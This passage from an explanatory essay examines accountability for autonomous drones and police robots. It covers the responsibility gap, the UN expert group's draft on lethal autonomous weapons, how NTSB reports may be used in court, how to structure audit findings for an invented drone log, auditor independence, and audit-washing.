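The Policing Project, which drafts model rules for police technology, describes how a police force might send robots to patrol some neighbourhoods and human officers to others. Even if nothing was wrong with any single patrol, the overall pattern would be the main concern. The project wants people to decide where police drones and robots patrol, and logs to record those commands automatically. It also wants police to disclose the purpose, type of incident, data collected and result of every deployment, which would let outsiders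 look for patterns themselves.

### Who answers for the decision

The people behind a drone each answer for different decisions:

| Role | Decisions to examine | What the person could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Sensors, thresholds, training data, stated limits | Test results and earlier faults |
| Operator | Routes, settings, whether to keep flying after a warning | The maker's stated limits and its own incident records |
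| Supervisor | Whether to step in | What the screen displayed, and how much time was left |
| Commander | Which targets, area and duration to authorise | Tests of the weapon and reports of civilians nearby |

The supervisor is the easiest person to blame but often had the least control. Rahwan explains that a human supervisor serves partly as an "accountable entity", someone who would bear the consequences of a mistake and so has a reason to prevent it. This works only if the supervisor can act in time. The two MK30s each fell for four seconds, which left hardly any time to act, and the public record doesn't show whether the pilot could have prevented the February 2025 crash at Pendleton.

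Philosophers disagree about whether a machine's autonomy can leave nobody to blame. People normally hold the operator responsible for an ordinary machine that works as specified (*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, 2025). According to *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), Matthias argued that this breaks down for machines that learn, because no human can bear responsibility for a machine whose behavior nobody can predict. Sparrow extended this "responsibility gap" to lethal autonomous weapons. *The Accountability Horizon* also proves that accountability is impossible under certain formal conditions, so the question for a particular drone is whether it meets those conditions.

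*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) cites a work whose title expresses the opposite view, "No gap, but abundance". Many people shape what a drone does, and each can answer for a part. The danger is that they will all blame someone else. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* warns that responsibility may become "so diffuse as to lose its bite".

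The responsibility gap is hardest to dismiss in criminal law. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack. The people who launched the drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia chose a category of target, not those victims. Others reply that whoever deploys a weapon remains responsible for what it does and for the precautions taken before launch.

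*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) examines whether a commander who knows what a weapon can do "should have known" what it would do, which might be enough for a conviction under the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court. It objects that a weapon acting at machine speed may give the commander no warning before the harm. This objection is strongest for the first such strike. Once a commander has read that the same type of drone failed to clear a building and killed people beside it, a second launch over a similar street is much harder to excuse. Incident reports can therefore make it easier to hold commanders responsible, if the reports reach the people who authorise the next mission.

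In its December 2025 draft, the UN Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems provisionally agreed that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" and that states must ensure individual accountability through a human chain of command. Stop Killer Robots welcomed the first point but argued that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. The draft rules out blaming the drone but does not determine which person to blame instead. Castellanos-Jankiewicz objects that the experts' later report assigns no responsibility to the companies that build these weapons.

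A state or company can be required to explain itself and pay compensation even if no individual intended the harm. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* cites Crootof's proposal for "war torts", which would make states responsible for harm done by autonomous weapons. This wouldn't satisfy people who want to see someone punished, but it would let victims' families claim against the state responsible.

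### Investigators, courts and regulators

An injured person may be unable to use a safety investigator's conclusion about a crash in court. In the US, eCFR's *§ 835.2 Definitions* (2026) distinguishes two documents. A Board accident report contains the determinations of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), including the probable cause, and no part of it may be used as evidence in a suit for damages over the accident. A factual accident report contains the results of the investigator's work, and courts may admit it. Under a separate section of the Code of Federal Regulations, NTSB staff who testify can refer to the factual report but not the Board's report.

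According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2006), Congress intended the ban to keep the Board from getting entangled in lawsuits or having undue influence on them. Witnesses may also be more open with an investigator whose conclusions can't be used against them, although the facts they supply can still be used in court.

An injured person can use the times and heights in a factual report, but needs other evidence to prove the cause. Getting that evidence may require an expert and access to the drone's software, which the company controls.

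A regulator can act when a rule is broken, even if nobody was hurt and the cause is unknown. In the invented log, the drone came within 6 metres of an obstacle and harmed nobody. If the 10-metre limit were law, the regulator could penalise the operator. A court would have no damages to award, and a safety investigator might never open a case.

### What the report should contain

Government auditing offers a good model for the report. GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024) apply to performance audits that began on or after 15 December 2025. A chapter of an older edition, *Field Work Standards for Performance Audits*, treats an audit's objectives as questions to answer by assessing evidence against criteria. Findings in this tradition have four elements. For the invented log, they might read as follows:

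| Element | Finding |
|---|---|
| Criterion (what should have happened) | The drone should stay at least 10 metres from obstacles and recover within 2 seconds of any breach. The operator adopted this rule before the flight. |
| Condition (what did happen) | The drone came within 6 metres and took 3 seconds to recover. A sensor error of 1 metre could bring the recovery within the limit. |
| Cause | Not established. The log does not show whether the planner received the obstacle's position. |
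| Effect | No contact and no injury. |

The date when the operator set its limit matters, because an operator that had already read the log could choose a limit of 5 metres and pass. "Not established" is an acceptable entry for the cause, and more useful than a guess, if the report also lists the remaining possible explanations and the records needed to decide between them.

The report should identify the exact software and settings, any gaps in the evidence, and everyone who handled the evidence. It should also name who asked for the audit and who paid for it. Casper and colleagues conclude that readers can't properly interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditors had and which methods they used. "We found no fault in the detector" is much stronger evidence if the auditor ran the detector on 10,000 images than if the auditor read the maker's summary. Each recommendation should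 have a deadline and a named person responsible for it, so that a later auditor can check what was done about it.

### Independence and secrecy

The auditor should be independent of the maker, the operator and anyone whose decisions are in question. After a military strike, the auditor should come from outside the chain of command that ordered it. Depending on one client for repeat business can also compromise an auditor. The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms, partly addresses this by barring an auditor from auditing the same company for more than ten consecutive years, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. A maker's internal auditors are not independent, but they have the best access and can often find a fault first. An outside auditor can then check their work.

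Some material, such as customers' addresses, trade secrets, and details that would help someone jam or hijack a drone, has to stay out of the public version. The Policing Project generally wants police to announce in advance where patrol robots will go, but might allow an exception if the agency documents significant reasons for secrecy. The same condition would suit audit reports. The auditor should see the withheld material, and the public version should explain what kind of material is missing and why. It should still include the rule and whether the drone met it. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* points out that without such a requirement, a state could hold all the evidence needed to establish its responsibility and disclose none of it at home.

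### When an audit is only a formality

The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* uses "audit-washing" for inadequate audits that give false assurance and let a company take credit for work it hasn't done. An audit can do this by measuring a company against its own goals. Under a settlement with a US regulator, Google submitted a privacy assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against some of its services during the same period. Amazon likewise judged its drone's sidewalk landing in October 2025 by whether the drone had acted as Amazon designed it to.

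Independent auditors may still lack the power to make a company act on their findings. Facebook commissioned outside auditors to examine its civil rights record, and their July 2020 report was harshly critical. But the company was not obliged to act on it, and its chief operating officer said Facebook would not make every change the auditors called for.

Defenders of audits can reply that even this one made public criticism that the company would not have published by itself. Laura Murphy, who led it, later wrote that it had produced important "tangible outcomes", though she was judging her own work. The German Marshall Fund also favors keeping audits. It argues that they can make hidden systems visible and prompt companies to examine their own processes, if there are clear standards for who conducts an audit, what it covers, why, and how. It notes that financial audits transformed business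 in the last century.

Drones may be easier to audit well than social networks, because many of the rules involve distances, heights and times. But for the same reason, auditors may check only what they can measure. An operator could pass a 10-metre test on every flight while sending all its drones over one school, and the audit report would be accurate but omit the more important problem.

Consequences are the best protection against an audit that changes nothing. For police robots, the Policing Project recommends routine audits by officials such as state attorneys general or inspectors general. It also recommends either letting people sue when violations harm them or giving an independent body the power to provide redress. A buyer or regulator without such powers can still ask a drone operator for last year's audit findings and check which ones led to a changed setting, a new procedure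 or a cancelled flight.
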